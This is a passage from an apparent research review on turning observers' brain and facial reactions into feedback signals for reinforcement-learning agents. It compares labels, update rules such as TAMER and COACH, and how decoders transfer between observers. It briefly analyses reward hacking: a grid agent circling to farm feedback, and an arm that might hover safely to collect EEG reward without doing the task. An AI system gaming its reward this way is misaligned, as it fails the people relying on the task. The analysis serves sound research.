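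A decoder could use any row of this table. The three-class label is especially vulnerable to this in the robot task, because poor play was smooth, fast movement towards the wrong goal and worst-case play was abrupt movement. A response to jerky motion would separate these two classes even in someone who did not know what the arm was supposed to do. Time is another confound. Late in a long Flappy Bird episode nearly every window is good, so slow drift in the blood signal or growing boredom could help predict the label.

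The timing of the signal adds to the doubt, because blood flow lags behind brain activity by five to seven seconds and the point of failure usually comes only a few seconds before the episode is lost. A six-second window that ends three seconds after the switch is labelled "bad", yet half of it predates the failure and the blood response to the failure has barely begun. If the episode ends a second later and the next one starts straight away, the response will peak in windows labelled "good". *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, a follow-up from the same group, lists this delay as an unsolved problem.

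Some extra episodes would narrow the possibilities. An arm that moves jerkily but still delivers the cube would separate movement from quality, and an agent that plays badly for a while and then recovers would separate quality from the final result. The crossed design described in the previous section would control for rarity. The robot task already includes smooth failures, so adding jerky successes would complete the comparison with little extra work.

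### Whose surprise the distance measures

The continuous label looks like a measure of skill. At each step, the researchers compared the agent's action with those of ten near-optimal policies and averaged the ten differences. They used ten because a task often has several good solutions. For Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird, where the agent picks from a short list of actions, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

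E_k = Σ a_i log(a_i / π_k,i)

Here a_i is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, and π_k,i is the probability that expert policy k gives to action i. Only the term for the action taken, a, is nonzero, so the formula reduces to −log π_k(a). This is the definition of surprise with the expert's probability in place of the observer's, so the label measures how surprised a person would be if she expected the agent to play like the expert.

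For an observer who expects the agent to play like the experts, the label is a reasonable stand-in for her action surprise at the first bad move, but not for long. Suppose the experts give a bad move a probability of 0.01, which is a surprise of 6.64 bits. After five such moves, the observer may think another one is 80 per cent likely, which reduces her surprise to 0.32 bits, but the label stays at 6.64. The label also doesn't measure how much harm a move does. The experts may rarely flap a moment early, for example, but doing so may still get the bird safely through the gap.

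For the robot arm, whose movements vary continuously, the difference is the ordinary distance between two movements. Averaging this distance over ten experts can give the same error to an agent that matches some of them and an agent that matches none. Suppose five experts steer one unit left around an obstacle and five steer one unit right. An agent that steers one unit left matches five experts and is two units from the other five, so its average error is 1. An agent that does nothing is one unit from all ten, so its average error is also 1. The distance to the nearest expert would be 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

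*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* acknowledges that labels of this kind describe the agent's optimality and may not match the participant's judgement. It assumes that people judge roughly as a near-optimal policy would. Akinola and colleagues made the same assumption when they took correct answers from a path planner. The paper's decoders did not consistently do better with the finer label. With recordings of people who only watched, the continuous label gave the best learning in one set-up, but the two-class label was best when the researchers pooled recordings of watching and controlling.

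### Asking people for the label

The obvious way to learn a person's judgement is to ask them. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023) had 40 people pose for a robot photographer, then watch the video of their own session and rate each of the robot's actions from 1 to 7 on how good at photography, socially appropriate and entertaining it was. People found it easier to remember their impressions when they rated after each photograph than after three photographs.

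The decoder received the reactions and the type of action the robot had taken. Its average error on photographic skill was 1.16 points, lower than that of a program that always gave the average rating. On the other two scales it did not reliably beat that program. Some of its accuracy on skill may have come from the action type rather than the face.

Researchers can also ask people about surprise directly. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, had 60 people in virtual reality follow a robot through a warehouse. The simulation paused periodically so they could rate how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. Every pair of ratings had an absolute correlation above 0.6, and a single factor accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in all three.

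The robot spent 40 seconds at a time navigating well and 20 seconds either spinning on the spot or driving the wrong way, so everything unexpected it did was also bad. We therefore can't conclude from the ratings that people are unable to distinguish surprise from incompetence. The surprise and competence ratings might have differed more if the robot had sometimes found a clever short cut. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) uses the same data but leaves out the surprise ratings because surprise can be positive or negative depending on the context.

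Facial reactions also have this ambiguity of sign. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) shows a person reacting in much the same way when a robot put a pipe into a bin correctly and when it pushed the bin with the pipe by mistake. It also reports that reactions to errors began on average 0.02 seconds before coders judged the error to have started, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds. An error label that switches on at the coded start will therefore often be wrong for part of the reaction, even if everyone agrees that the event was an error.

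### What speaks for each label

Reward is the easiest label to get right, because the designer sets the payoffs, pays observers accordingly and knows the correct answer for every event. Spacing rewards several seconds apart also avoids time-aliasing. Reward is the only label tried so far that has produced a decoder that ranked outcomes in a second task. However, it does not account for what observers expect. If people stop frowning once drops become routine, the decoder learns to associate a blank face with bad outcomes, and its predictions from blank faces become less certain everywhere else.

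Advantage is the better label in principle when luck plays a large part, because a good grip still gets a good label if the can happens to slip. Computing it requires at least an approximate solution to the task. That is feasible for a bus on a grid but not for a coffee robot in a hallway, where nobody can compute the value of every state. The designer also has to choose whether to compute advantage under the ideal policy or the agent's current one, and the dog trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study gave ratings that matched neither perfectly.

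Distance from expert play requires trained experts but no value function, and it provides a label at every step. It suits applications in which any departure from the standard procedure matters. For the reasons above, it should not be interpreted as a reward, though the good-or-bad version at least doesn't imply how harmful a departure was.

Ratings are the only labels here that can contradict the designer's judgment. An observer who disliked a correct but brusque movement will rate it low, even if a path planner would label it optimal. But collecting ratings takes people's time, and an opinion formed while watching a video afterwards may differ from the one behind the original facial reaction. Kim and others who train on perceived errors stage violations of what people expect instead of asking for ratings, but then the label comes from the staging, and the observer's own view is again assumed.

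Neither project used labels that depend on the observer's own forecast, which the viewing session in the previous section would supply. These labels take more work to collect, but unlike labels computed from the agent's behaviour, they can differ between two people watching the same clip. Suppose a drop is worth −1 to both observers, but only the one who trusted the arm frowns. A decoder trained on reward labels would have to treat the difference in their reactions as noise, while prediction-error labels would account for it.

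A designer who can run only one session should record the reward, the advantage where it can be computed, and the observer's stated expectation for every event, then train the same network on each label at the same moments. A label should be kept only if its decoder beats a program that always answers with the average, tested on people who were not in the training data. If only the reward decoder passes, the designer should still check whether it misreads expected drops more often than unexpected ones. If reactions tracked reward alone, there would be no reason to expect a difference.

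## Feeding the decoded signal to a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm uses the number a decoder outputs to change what the agent does. If the number measures how good an outcome was, the algorithm should add up the numbers that follow an action, as reinforcement learning does with rewards. If the number already evaluates the action, adding up later numbers counts the same success several times. If it measures surprise, it has no direction, so the algorithm can't use it to decide whether to encourage or discourage the action.

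Most of the evidence on these update rules comes from people who taught agents by pressing buttons or moving sliders. That feedback was deliberate, unlike a spectator's frown. The mathematics also applies to decoded reactions, but findings about how people give feedback may not.

### Feedback as a fixed judgement

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, describe the best-known early method, their own TAMER framework. A trainer watches the agent and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. Knox and Stone assume that she already knows where the agent's behaviour is leading, so her signal resembles an action value more than a reward. The program works in three steps:

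1. It assigns each button press to the actions just before it, allowing for the trainer's reaction time of about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.
2. It fits a model, H(s, a), that predicts the feedback she would give to action a in state s.
3. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and does not look further ahead.

Looking further ahead would be a mistake if the assumption holds. Suppose the sorting arm is three moves from delivering a can worth +2, with the discount factor γ at 0.9. A trainer who rates each move by the discounted value of the delivery it leads to gives 1.62, 1.8 and 2. A program that treats these ratings as rewards computes 1.62 + 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.86, which counts the can three times. A six-move detour to deliver the same can would score 7.09, so the arm would learn to take the detour.

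TAMER also assumes that the trainer's standard does not change. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) calls such feedback policy-independent, because it depends on how good the action is and not on how the agent usually behaves.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that TAMER can fail when the trainer's standard for reward changes. They trained a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, using many rapid button presses that added up to a large reward, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it with one press, it drove forward. The single press was smaller than the feedback the program had predicted, so it lowered the estimate for staying still below the estimate for moving. The trainer was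 one of the researchers and had set up the case to provoke this failure, so it shows that the failure can occur but not how often.

### Feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the dog-training experiment described in the second section, in which the same step drew praise from people who had watched a bad dog and criticism from those who had watched a passable or a good one. The bad-dog group's ratings differed reliably from those of each other group, which did not differ from each other. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points. In the bad-dog group, the median was +24 and the average was +9.8, so a minority must have rated the step harshly.

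Earlier projects found that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, but fatigue would also reduce feedback. Fatigue can't explain why the rating changed sign between groups that had watched the same number of rounds.

However, the experiment doesn't show that people compute an advantage. Participants had already been told that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", and had seen an example, so they had expectations about what it would do. A dog that did better than usual also did better than they expected, so advantage over the current policy and the trainer's own prediction error have the same sign here.

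COACH changes the agent's policy directly after each piece of feedback f:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) gives larger steps to actions the agent rarely takes, which compensates for their rarity.

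The rule improves the policy on average if the average feedback equals Q(s, a) minus a quantity that doesn't depend on the action. The advantage meets this condition because it subtracts V(s). An observer's prediction error also meets it, even if her forecast was wrong, as long as she made the forecast before the agent chose its action.

The two observers in the second section illustrate this. Observer A's errors averaged −0.3 for the middle grip and −1.2 for the rim, and Observer B's averaged +1.8 and +0.9. Suppose the arm takes each grip half the time and stores a preference x for the middle one, so that it picks the middle with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). COACH changes x by 0.5f after a middle grip and by −0.5f after a rim grip. With A watching, the average change is half of −0.15 plus half of +0.6, which is +0.225. With B it is half of +0.9 plus half of −0.45, which is also +0.225, so both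 observers teach the arm the same preference at the same speed. The two averages would no longer match if optimists watched one grip and pessimists the other.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared learning rules on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without crossing penalty squares. A program generated the feedback, so it matched each definition exactly. They ran every combination of rule and definition 99 times.

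| Learning rule | Task reward only | Fixed judgement of each move | Advantage over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which adds up future rewards | Learned the task | Failed by going in circles | Floundered for most of training; 14 per cent of runs still did badly after 100 rounds |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Learned fastest | Very poor at first; 29 per cent of runs never improved |
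| COACH | Poor, unless feedback also reached earlier actions | Learned almost as fast as TAMER | Learned fastest |

The agent went in circles because circling earned more discounted reward than finishing the task. Under the fixed judgement, each correct move earned +1 and reaching the goal earned +5. An agent that steps forward and back forever collects +1 on every second move, which is worth about 50 points at the discount factor of 0.99 that Q-learning used. Finishing the task by the shortest safe route is worth about 13.

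### What the convergence proofs cover

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked whether one learning rule could work without knowing in advance how a trainer gives feedback. They proved that E-COACH, a variant of COACH, converges under three types of feedback: the task's immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's preferred policy, and the action's advantage over the current policy. Like similar methods, it may converge to a policy that is only locally optimal.

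E-COACH credits each piece of feedback to every action so far in the round, discounted by γ for each step since the round began. With reward feedback, an action is therefore credited with all the rewards that follow it, which on average add up to its Q value. With advantage feedback, an action is credited on average with only its own advantage, because later advantages compare the policy with itself and so average zero. With matching feedback, the total is highest when every action matches.

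The original COACH leaves out the discount factor γ, and Shah and colleagues give a case where that matters. A longer route gives about 4 points and then 10, while a shorter one gives 10 immediately. The shorter route is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and takes the longer one. They also report that Q-learning handled advantage feedback well on their ten-by-ten grid, contrary to the results in the table. Their simulation had only ten runs, and they leave a proof for Q-learning to future work.

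None of the proofs covers an observer whose standard drifts, but the same arithmetic applies to her prediction errors under some conditions. In the second section, Observer A had an error of −1.2 when the arm reached for the rim and +1.5 when the can reached the bin. E-COACH would credit the grip with both reactions. Their sum, +0.3, is the reward minus what she expected before the arm moved (2 − 1.7), so her intermediate forecast cancels out. A program that recorded only the reaction to the outcome would credit a poor grip with the +1.5 that came from luck.

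For the cancellation to work, the decoded signal has to grow in proportion to the signed error, but the EEG studies of people watching someone else learn found no such effect. A cruder signal may be enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained Minecraft agents with a version of COACH that reduces feedback to +1, 0 or −1, and the agents learned from raw images in 10 to 15 minutes. In the can task, the error is positive after a success and negative after a failure for both A and B, so signs alone would give the middle grip an average of +0.6 and the rim grip 0 for either observer.

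Silence is harder to interpret. When a trainer presses nothing, her feedback is zero, and the instructions she was given can establish what zero means. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe a project in which researchers told trainers that the agent would take their silence as either approval or disapproval, and the agent did well only if it interpreted silence accordingly. Spectators get no instructions about what a blank face should mean, but a decoder still outputs a number for it.

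The algorithm also has to match each reaction to the right action. MacGlashan and colleagues credited each press to the action 0.2 seconds earlier and, with less weight, to the actions before that. The weight fell to about a fifth after one second. Facial reactions can begin before an event such as a failure, so a program that waits for the event will miss the start of the reaction. Crediting earlier moves is still right here, because the observer is probably reacting to the move that made the failure likely.

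### An observer who gets used to success

The choice of rule matters most once the agent starts to improve. Suppose Observer B begins with an expected value of −0.4, and the arm takes the middle grip and delivers the can every time, for a reward of +2. After each delivery she moves her expected value halfway to the reward, so her first four prediction errors are 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3.

The table shows how three programs use her reactions. One averages the errors as if they were rewards. Another uses them as the advantage in the COACH rule. The third uses her surprise as a penalty in the same rule. The arm initially takes the middle grip half the time, and a learning rate of 1 makes the changes easy to see.

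| Delivery | Prediction error | Average error so far | Probability of the grip, errors as advantage | Surprise (bits) | Probability of the grip, surprise as penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2.4 | 2.4 | 0.77 | 2.32 | 0.24 |
| Second | +1.2 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Third | +0.6 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Fourth | +0.3 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

When the program averages the decoded signal as reward, its estimate for a grip that has never failed falls. If it had earlier estimated the rim grip at 1, its estimate for the middle grip would drop below that after the fifth delivery, to 0.93, and the arm would switch to the worse grip. The wheeled robot made the same mistake, but there the trainer had chosen to press less.

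If the algorithm treats the decoded signal as an advantage, the fading does no harm as long as the observer and the arm learn at about the same speed. An action's advantage also shrinks as the agent adopts it, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, so a weaker reaction to the fourth delivery is consistent with the rule. But the observer's reactions fade because she gets used to success, while the advantage shrinks because the arm chooses the action more often. Here she learns faster, and the probability of the middle grip gets stuck near 0.84 with hardly any feedback left. Further improvement has to come from mistakes. If the arm now tries the rim and drops the can, her prediction error is −2.85, and the rule raises the probability of the middle grip to 0.98.

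The surprise penalty is largest on the first success, and it immediately halves the probability of the grip. A decoder calibrated on rare errors poses this risk because it may have learned to detect rarity rather than error. If so, it would classify the arm's first improvement as a mistake.

Reactions that grow over time raise a different problem. As a failing action becomes the agent's habit, the action's advantage over the current policy moves towards zero, but people in the studies of repeated failure grew more frustrated. COACH would treat their growing frustration as a sign that the action was getting worse relative to the agent's usual behaviour.

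### Where the signal enters the algorithm

A designer who has both a task reward and human feedback must also decide where to combine them. Knox and Stone tested four ways to do this, using a model H of a trainer's button presses and an agent that learned from task rewards. The tasks were driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart.

- Reward shaping adds a multiple of H to each reward.
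- Q augmentation adds it to the action values, both when the agent chooses and when it learns.
- Action biasing adds it only when the agent chooses.
- Control sharing lets H pick the action some of the time.

Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks, followed by Q augmentation. Reward shaping did worst, and on the pole task it made no significant difference even at its best setting. Knox and Stone conclude that feedback helps most when it steers the agent's choices and least when it alters what the agent learns from its own experience. That fits their view that the trainer's signal is already a judgement of long-term value.

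A brain signal has since produced a similar ranking. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* reports on a simulated arm that learned to pick up a cube, partly from episodes that 21 people had watched or controlled while their brain blood flow was recorded. Adding the decoded signal to the action values clearly helped. Using it to choose which experiences to revisit helped a little, and adding it to the reward did little or nothing. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, performance fell towards that of an agent that learned from the same episodes without the brain signal, so the gains came from the signal itself. Each learning curve averages only five runs on one task.

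The decoder's labels indicated whether the arm's move was near-optimal, which may be why the signal was more useful as an action value than as a reward. The researchers' explanation, which may also be true, is that the action values influence the policy most directly.

The table sums up which use suits each quantity.

| What the signal measures | Use that fits | What goes wrong if the program adds it to the reward |
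|---|---|---|
| Outcome value | Reward | Nothing |
| Fixed judgement of an action | Choosing actions, or adding to action values | It counts one success at every step that leads to it |
| Advantage, or the observer's signed prediction error | Direct change to the policy, as in COACH | A good action seems to lose value as reactions fade |
| Surprise | Choosing which experiences to revisit | It rewards or punishes novelty, whether good or bad |

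The last row is a suggestion. Surprise could be used to choose which experiences the algorithm revisits more often, because that choice doesn't require knowing whether the signal is positive or negative. The blood-flow study used decoded performance for this instead.

### Error probability as a reward

Current EEG systems mostly add the decoded signal to the reward, the option that did worst in those comparisons. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to carry a can past obstacles to a goal. The task reward was sparse, with only points for success and penalties for collisions. At every step they added a weighted 1 − p, where p is the decoded probability of an error. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts, compared with none under the sparse reward alone and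 54 per cent with a hand-made reward for staying close to an ideal path.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a later study from the same group, uses 0.5 − p instead, which adds almost nothing when the decoder is uncertain. It also varies the weight.

| Weight on the EEG term | Success rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | ±0.38 |
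| 0.1 | 0.33 | ±0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | ±0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | ±0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | ±0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | ±0.32 |

The standard deviations are nearly as large as they could be. If every result were either 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be 0.41 for an average of 0.22 and 0.48 for an average of 0.37. The arm must usually have either learned the task or failed completely. If each row comes from five runs, the gap of 0.15 between the sparse reward and the best weight has a standard error of about 0.26. With sixty runs, the standard error would be about 0.08, but the gap would still be the largest of the five tried. The study repeated its best weight with twelve decoders and five runs each, and nearly all of them learned faster than with the sparse reward, which is better evidence than the table.

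Kim and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the highest returns at 0.7, but in the later study 0.5 was already worse than no EEG at all. The later paper suggests that a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious, and the arm did collide least at 0.5. Another possibility, as with the circling agent, is that the arm learned to collect reward without delivering anything. At a weight of 0.5, an arm that hovers in a safe spot and gets p = 0.2 earns 0.15 per step, or 15 points in a hundred steps.

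Nobody watched the simulated arm in either study, which limits what the results show about observers. The EEG in both came from a public dataset of twelve people who had watched a different robot. The researchers trained each person's decoder on the other eleven people, then replayed that person's recordings while the arm learned. Neither paper gives a rule for matching recordings to the arm's actions. If a program played an error recording whenever the arm erred, it must already have had a way to identify errors, and the study measures how well the arm learns from noisy labels. If it played recordings regardless of what the arm did, the reward carried no information about the arm's actions, and something else must explain the improvement.

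The blood-flow study avoids this problem because each recording comes with the state and action the person was watching. But in the sessions where people only watched, the robot followed a script that was right about half the time, so there is no reason to think their expectations tracked the new agent's progress.

No observer in these studies could get used to the learning agent's success, lose patience with it, or be startled by its first good attempt. The learning algorithm that Kim and colleagues used keeps past steps in memory and reuses them. With a live observer, unlike with a replay, that memory could hold a strong reaction to an early delivery and a faint one to a later delivery by the same movement, and the algorithm would treat both as samples of one fixed reward.

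Cui and colleagues' driving game came closer to a live test because the bus changed its behaviour while people watched, but each person's single session was too short to show fading. A direct test would have two groups react to the same attempts by a learning arm, one in the original order and the other in shuffled order. Only the first group would see steady progress. If reactions to successful deliveries fade in that group alone, the observers' expectations are the likely cause. Feeding both sets of reactions to a reward-based rule and to COACH would then show how much the fading impairs learning with each.

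## Testing whether a decoder transfers to observers who expect something else

Designers usually calibrate a decoder in one session and then use it unchanged for much longer, often with new people and a different agent. If the new observers trust the agent less than the original observers did, the decoder may fail even though their reactions encode the same quantity. How it fails depends on what that quantity is, and we can work this out from the numbers for the two observers of the single can.

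### A threshold carried from one observer to another

Observer A gives the arm a 0.9 chance of delivering the can and Observer B gives it 0.2. A delivery is worth +2 and a drop −1. Suppose a decoder recovers the quantity behind A's reactions perfectly, and the designer sets its threshold midway between her reactions to a success and a failure. The midpoint is a realistic choice, since the classifier in *Task-dependent signal variations in EEG error-related potentials for brain-computer interfaces*, by Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, has its boundary halfway between the average error and average correct responses.

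| What reactions encode | A's success and failure | Threshold | B's success and failure | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value | +2 and −1 | 0.5 | +2 and −1 | Both classified correctly |
| Signed prediction error | +0.3 and −2.7 | −1.2 | +2.4 and −0.6 | Success correct, failure missed |
| Surprise (bits) | 0.15 and 3.32 | 1.74 | 2.32 and 0.32 | Success classified as an error, failure as a success |

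If reactions encode outcome value, A's threshold works for B unchanged. If they encode signed prediction error, B's disappointment at a drop is mild enough to fall on the success side of A's threshold, so an arm learning from this decoder would get approval for everything it did. If they encode surprise, the arm would be punished for every delivery and rewarded for every drop.

The prediction-error decoder makes the opposite mistake when the designer calibrates it on B and applies it to A. A's mild pleasure at a success (+0.3) falls below the resulting threshold of +0.9, so the decoder catches every failure but also flags every success as a failure.

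A threshold can still work after a smaller change in expectation. If an observer gives success a probability p, her prediction error is 3 − 3p after a success and −3p after a failure. A threshold calibrated on an observer who gave success a probability p₀ lies at 1.5 − 3p₀, so it separates the two events if p is within 0.5 of p₀. A's threshold therefore works for anyone who gives the arm more than a 0.4 chance of success.

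A surprise decoder tolerates less change in observers' expectations. Its threshold corresponds to an event with a probability of √(p₀(1 − p₀)), which is 0.3 for A. The decoder detects failures only when observers think they are less than 30 per cent likely. Between 30 and 70 per cent it classifies everything as a success, and above 70 per cent it classifies failures as successes and successes as failures.

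Real signals are noisy, so the decoder fails more gradually. If the noise in a prediction-error signal has a standard deviation of 1, the decoder detects 93 per cent of A's failures and raises a false alarm after 7 per cent of her successes. With B it detects only 27 per cent of failures and raises almost no false alarms.

The decoder still ranks B's reactions as well as A's, because a success and a failure differ by 3 for both. Researchers often measure ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct event. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC here is 0.98 for both observers, so you can't tell from it that the threshold is in the wrong place. In Cui and colleagues' sorting-arm result, too, the ranking carried over but the level of the scores did not. If reactions encoded surprise instead, B's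 AUC would fall well below 0.5.

### Other causes of failed transfer

A decoder can also fail on a new task because the response comes earlier or later, which can produce the same pattern of misses as a change in expectation. Iturrate and colleagues had ten people watch a cursor in two tasks. In one, a circle jumped to one of three rectangles, and in the other, a square moved one step at a time along a row or column. In both tasks, 20 per cent of the moves were wrong.

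| Decoder trained on | Tested on | Errors caught | Correct moves recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Square | 73% | 84% |
| Circle | Square | 51% | 90% |
| Circle | Circle | 78% | 89% |
| Square | Circle | 66% | 83% |

The decoder that moved from the circle to the square missed far more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Iturrate and colleagues attribute most of the loss to timing. The peaks came at different moments in the two tasks, while their heights mostly did not differ reliably. A decoder trained on a trough at 500 ms does badly when the trough comes at 450 ms. A prediction-error decoder would also miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms if observers trusted the cursor less, but the error rate was the same in both tasks, so observers who had learned it had no reason to trust one cursor less than the other. The loss varied widely between people.

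Eye movements also made the decoder transfer less well. When the goal was on the right, a correct move drew the eyes to the right and a wrong one drew them elsewhere, and the electrodes near the eyes picked up the difference. Without a filter to remove this activity, the decoder did better on the goal position it had trained on, but its accuracy fell by 17 points for errors and 14 for correct moves when the goal was somewhere else. With the filter, accuracy fell by about 6 points for each.

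The pace of the task seems to matter less. In *Spatial filters yield stable features for error-related potentials across conditions*, Iwane, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2016) had eight people watch a cursor that moved every 1.5, 0.8 or 0.6 seconds and went wrong 30 per cent of the time at every pace. With a standard method, the decoder's AUC was about 0.72 when it was trained and tested at the same pace and about 0.70 when the paces differed.

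Decoders also lose little performance over time. In the same paper, the AUC for six other people fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.81–0.83 when the decoder came from a session 50 to 643 days away. *Invariance and variability in interaction error-related potentials* also reports that a person's responses hardly change over time, and attributes most of the variation between experiments to the mental work of judging whether an action was right.

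The kind of error also matters. Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, recorded ten people playing a video game with two kinds of error. In one, the cursor moved in a different direction from the joystick, and in the other, it hit a falling block. According to the table compiled by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, joystick errors produced a negative peak 287 ms after they began. Collisions produced one after 2 ms, presumably because players saw them coming. Joystick errors made up 55 per cent of events and collisions 15 per cent, so moving a decoder from one kind of error to the other would also change the error rate.

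Errors of the same general kind can also differ in how visible they are. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from people watching an agent navigate a maze. Their decoder was right 77 per cent of the time when the agent moved into a wrong square and 72 per cent when it wrongly stayed where it was. Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023), in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, found that the response depends on the size of an error and on how small an error the person can perceive. Two observers with the same expectations may therefore react differently if one can perceive smaller errors than the other.

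### How far published studies changed expectations

Researchers have applied decoders to new games, new people and new roles with some success. These results are evidence about the effect of expectation only if the observers expected a different level of performance in the new setting.

Xu and colleagues tested transfer between three simple games: Wobble, in which a cursor moves left or right towards a target; Catch, in which a cart moves to catch a falling egg; and the maze. Five people watched an agent play all three, with one move every 1.5 seconds. On the maze, a decoder trained on Catch scored an AUC of 0.81 and one trained on Wobble scored 0.69, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the maze itself. The maze decoder scored 0.79 on Catch and 0.68 on Wobble, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 for decoders trained on those games.

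This is good evidence that the response to a wrong move has much the same form in different games, at least within one person and at one pace. We can learn little from it about expectation, because Xu and colleagues give no error rates for the recording sessions, and a shifted threshold would not change the AUC anyway. The learning agent, however, did depend on a threshold, which the researchers had chosen to maximise accuracy on the training data.

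Kim, Kirchner and colleagues calibrated their decoder while people watched a gesture-controlled robot, then tested it while people commanded the robot. It reached a balanced accuracy of about 90 per cent in the test. But the error rate barely changed between the two stages. It averaged 11 per cent in calibration, and in the test it averaged 11 per cent for the simulated robot and 8 per cent for the real one.

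The start of the test might have been more informative, because an untrained robot makes many mistakes and its user soon learns to expect them. Kim and colleagues avoided that phase by first teaching the robot some gestures with perfect feedback. One participant did start with an untrained robot, and the decoder's balanced accuracy was 85 per cent. With the real robot, the decoder caught only three of six errors for one person and four of seven for another. These counts are too small to tell whether expectation played a part. It is also unclear whether frequent errors made the decoder miss more of them or the reverse, because a missed error rewards a wrong action and so leads to more errors.

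Poole and Lee (2023), in *Error-related Potential Variability*, came closer to varying expectations, although that was not their aim. Nine people played two games and watched a program play them. In one, a square moving towards a goal went the wrong way 20 per cent of the time, whoever was in control. In the other, a circle had to avoid oncoming obstacles, and the error rate depended on the player's skill. The program was only partly trained and typically collided more often than the people did.

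In both the obstacle game and the goal game, a decoder trained on players and tested on spectators missed more errors, but raised fewer false alarms, than one trained on spectators and tested on players. A simple explanation that fits both games is that playing produced a larger positive peak at about 400 ms than watching, so a threshold set on players' responses was too strict for spectators. Signed prediction errors would also produce this pattern in the obstacle game, because spectators of a clumsy program would expect collisions and be less disappointed by each one. But that explanation doesn't fit the goal game, where the error rate was the same for players and spectators.

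Iwane, Iturrate and Chavarriaga (2021), in *Invariability of EEG error-related potentials during continuous feedback protocols*, had people watch a cursor that went wrong at either predictable or unpredictable points on its path. The response came later at the unpredictable points, and decoders trained on one kind of error performed only slightly worse on the other. However, an observer can know where an error might happen and still think it unlikely, so this result doesn't answer the question about success rates.

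*Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction* (Ferrez and Millán, 2008) reports the experiment with the largest change in error rate. Five people pressed keys to steer a cursor that went the wrong way 20 per cent of the time in one condition and 50 per cent in another. The difference between EEG responses to errors and to correct moves had the same shape in both conditions and was only slightly smaller at 50 per cent. If people had learned the error rate, surprise alone can't explain a difference at 50 per cent, but outcome value and signed prediction error both can. However, these people controlled the cursor and may have kept expecting it to move as they directed.

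Reducing the error rate is a weaker test. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024), in *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, trained a decoder on artificial EEG with 20 per cent errors. They tested it on four data sets, including recordings of people steering a snake in two games, one with 20 per cent errors and one with 5 per cent. Balanced accuracy was between 63 and 73 per cent. By the formulas above, making errors rarer would not cause a decoder calibrated at 20 per cent errors to fail, whichever of the three quantities it detected.

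The table applies the same formulas to the studies that fixed or reported an error rate, assuming that observers had learned the rate and ignoring noise.

| Study | Errors in training | Errors in test | Surprise decoder fails above | Prediction-error decoder fails above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, gesture robot | 11% | 8–11% | 31% | 61% |
| Iturrate and colleagues, two cursors | 20% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
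| Poole and Lee, goal game | 20% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, snake games | 20% | 5% and 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Ferrez and Millán, waveforms only | 20% | 50% | 40% | 70% |

None of them reached the rate at which a prediction-error decoder would fail.

### A test that changes the expectation and nothing else

The simplest test uses the two arms of different colours from the viewing session described earlier, plus a third arm. One of the original two succeeds nine times in ten, the other fails nine times in ten, and the third fails half the time. All three make the same movements at the same pace and differ only in how often they succeed.

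1. Ask observers for their forecasts during calibration and every test. If the forecasts for the three arms are similar, the test has not changed their expectations and a successful transfer means nothing.
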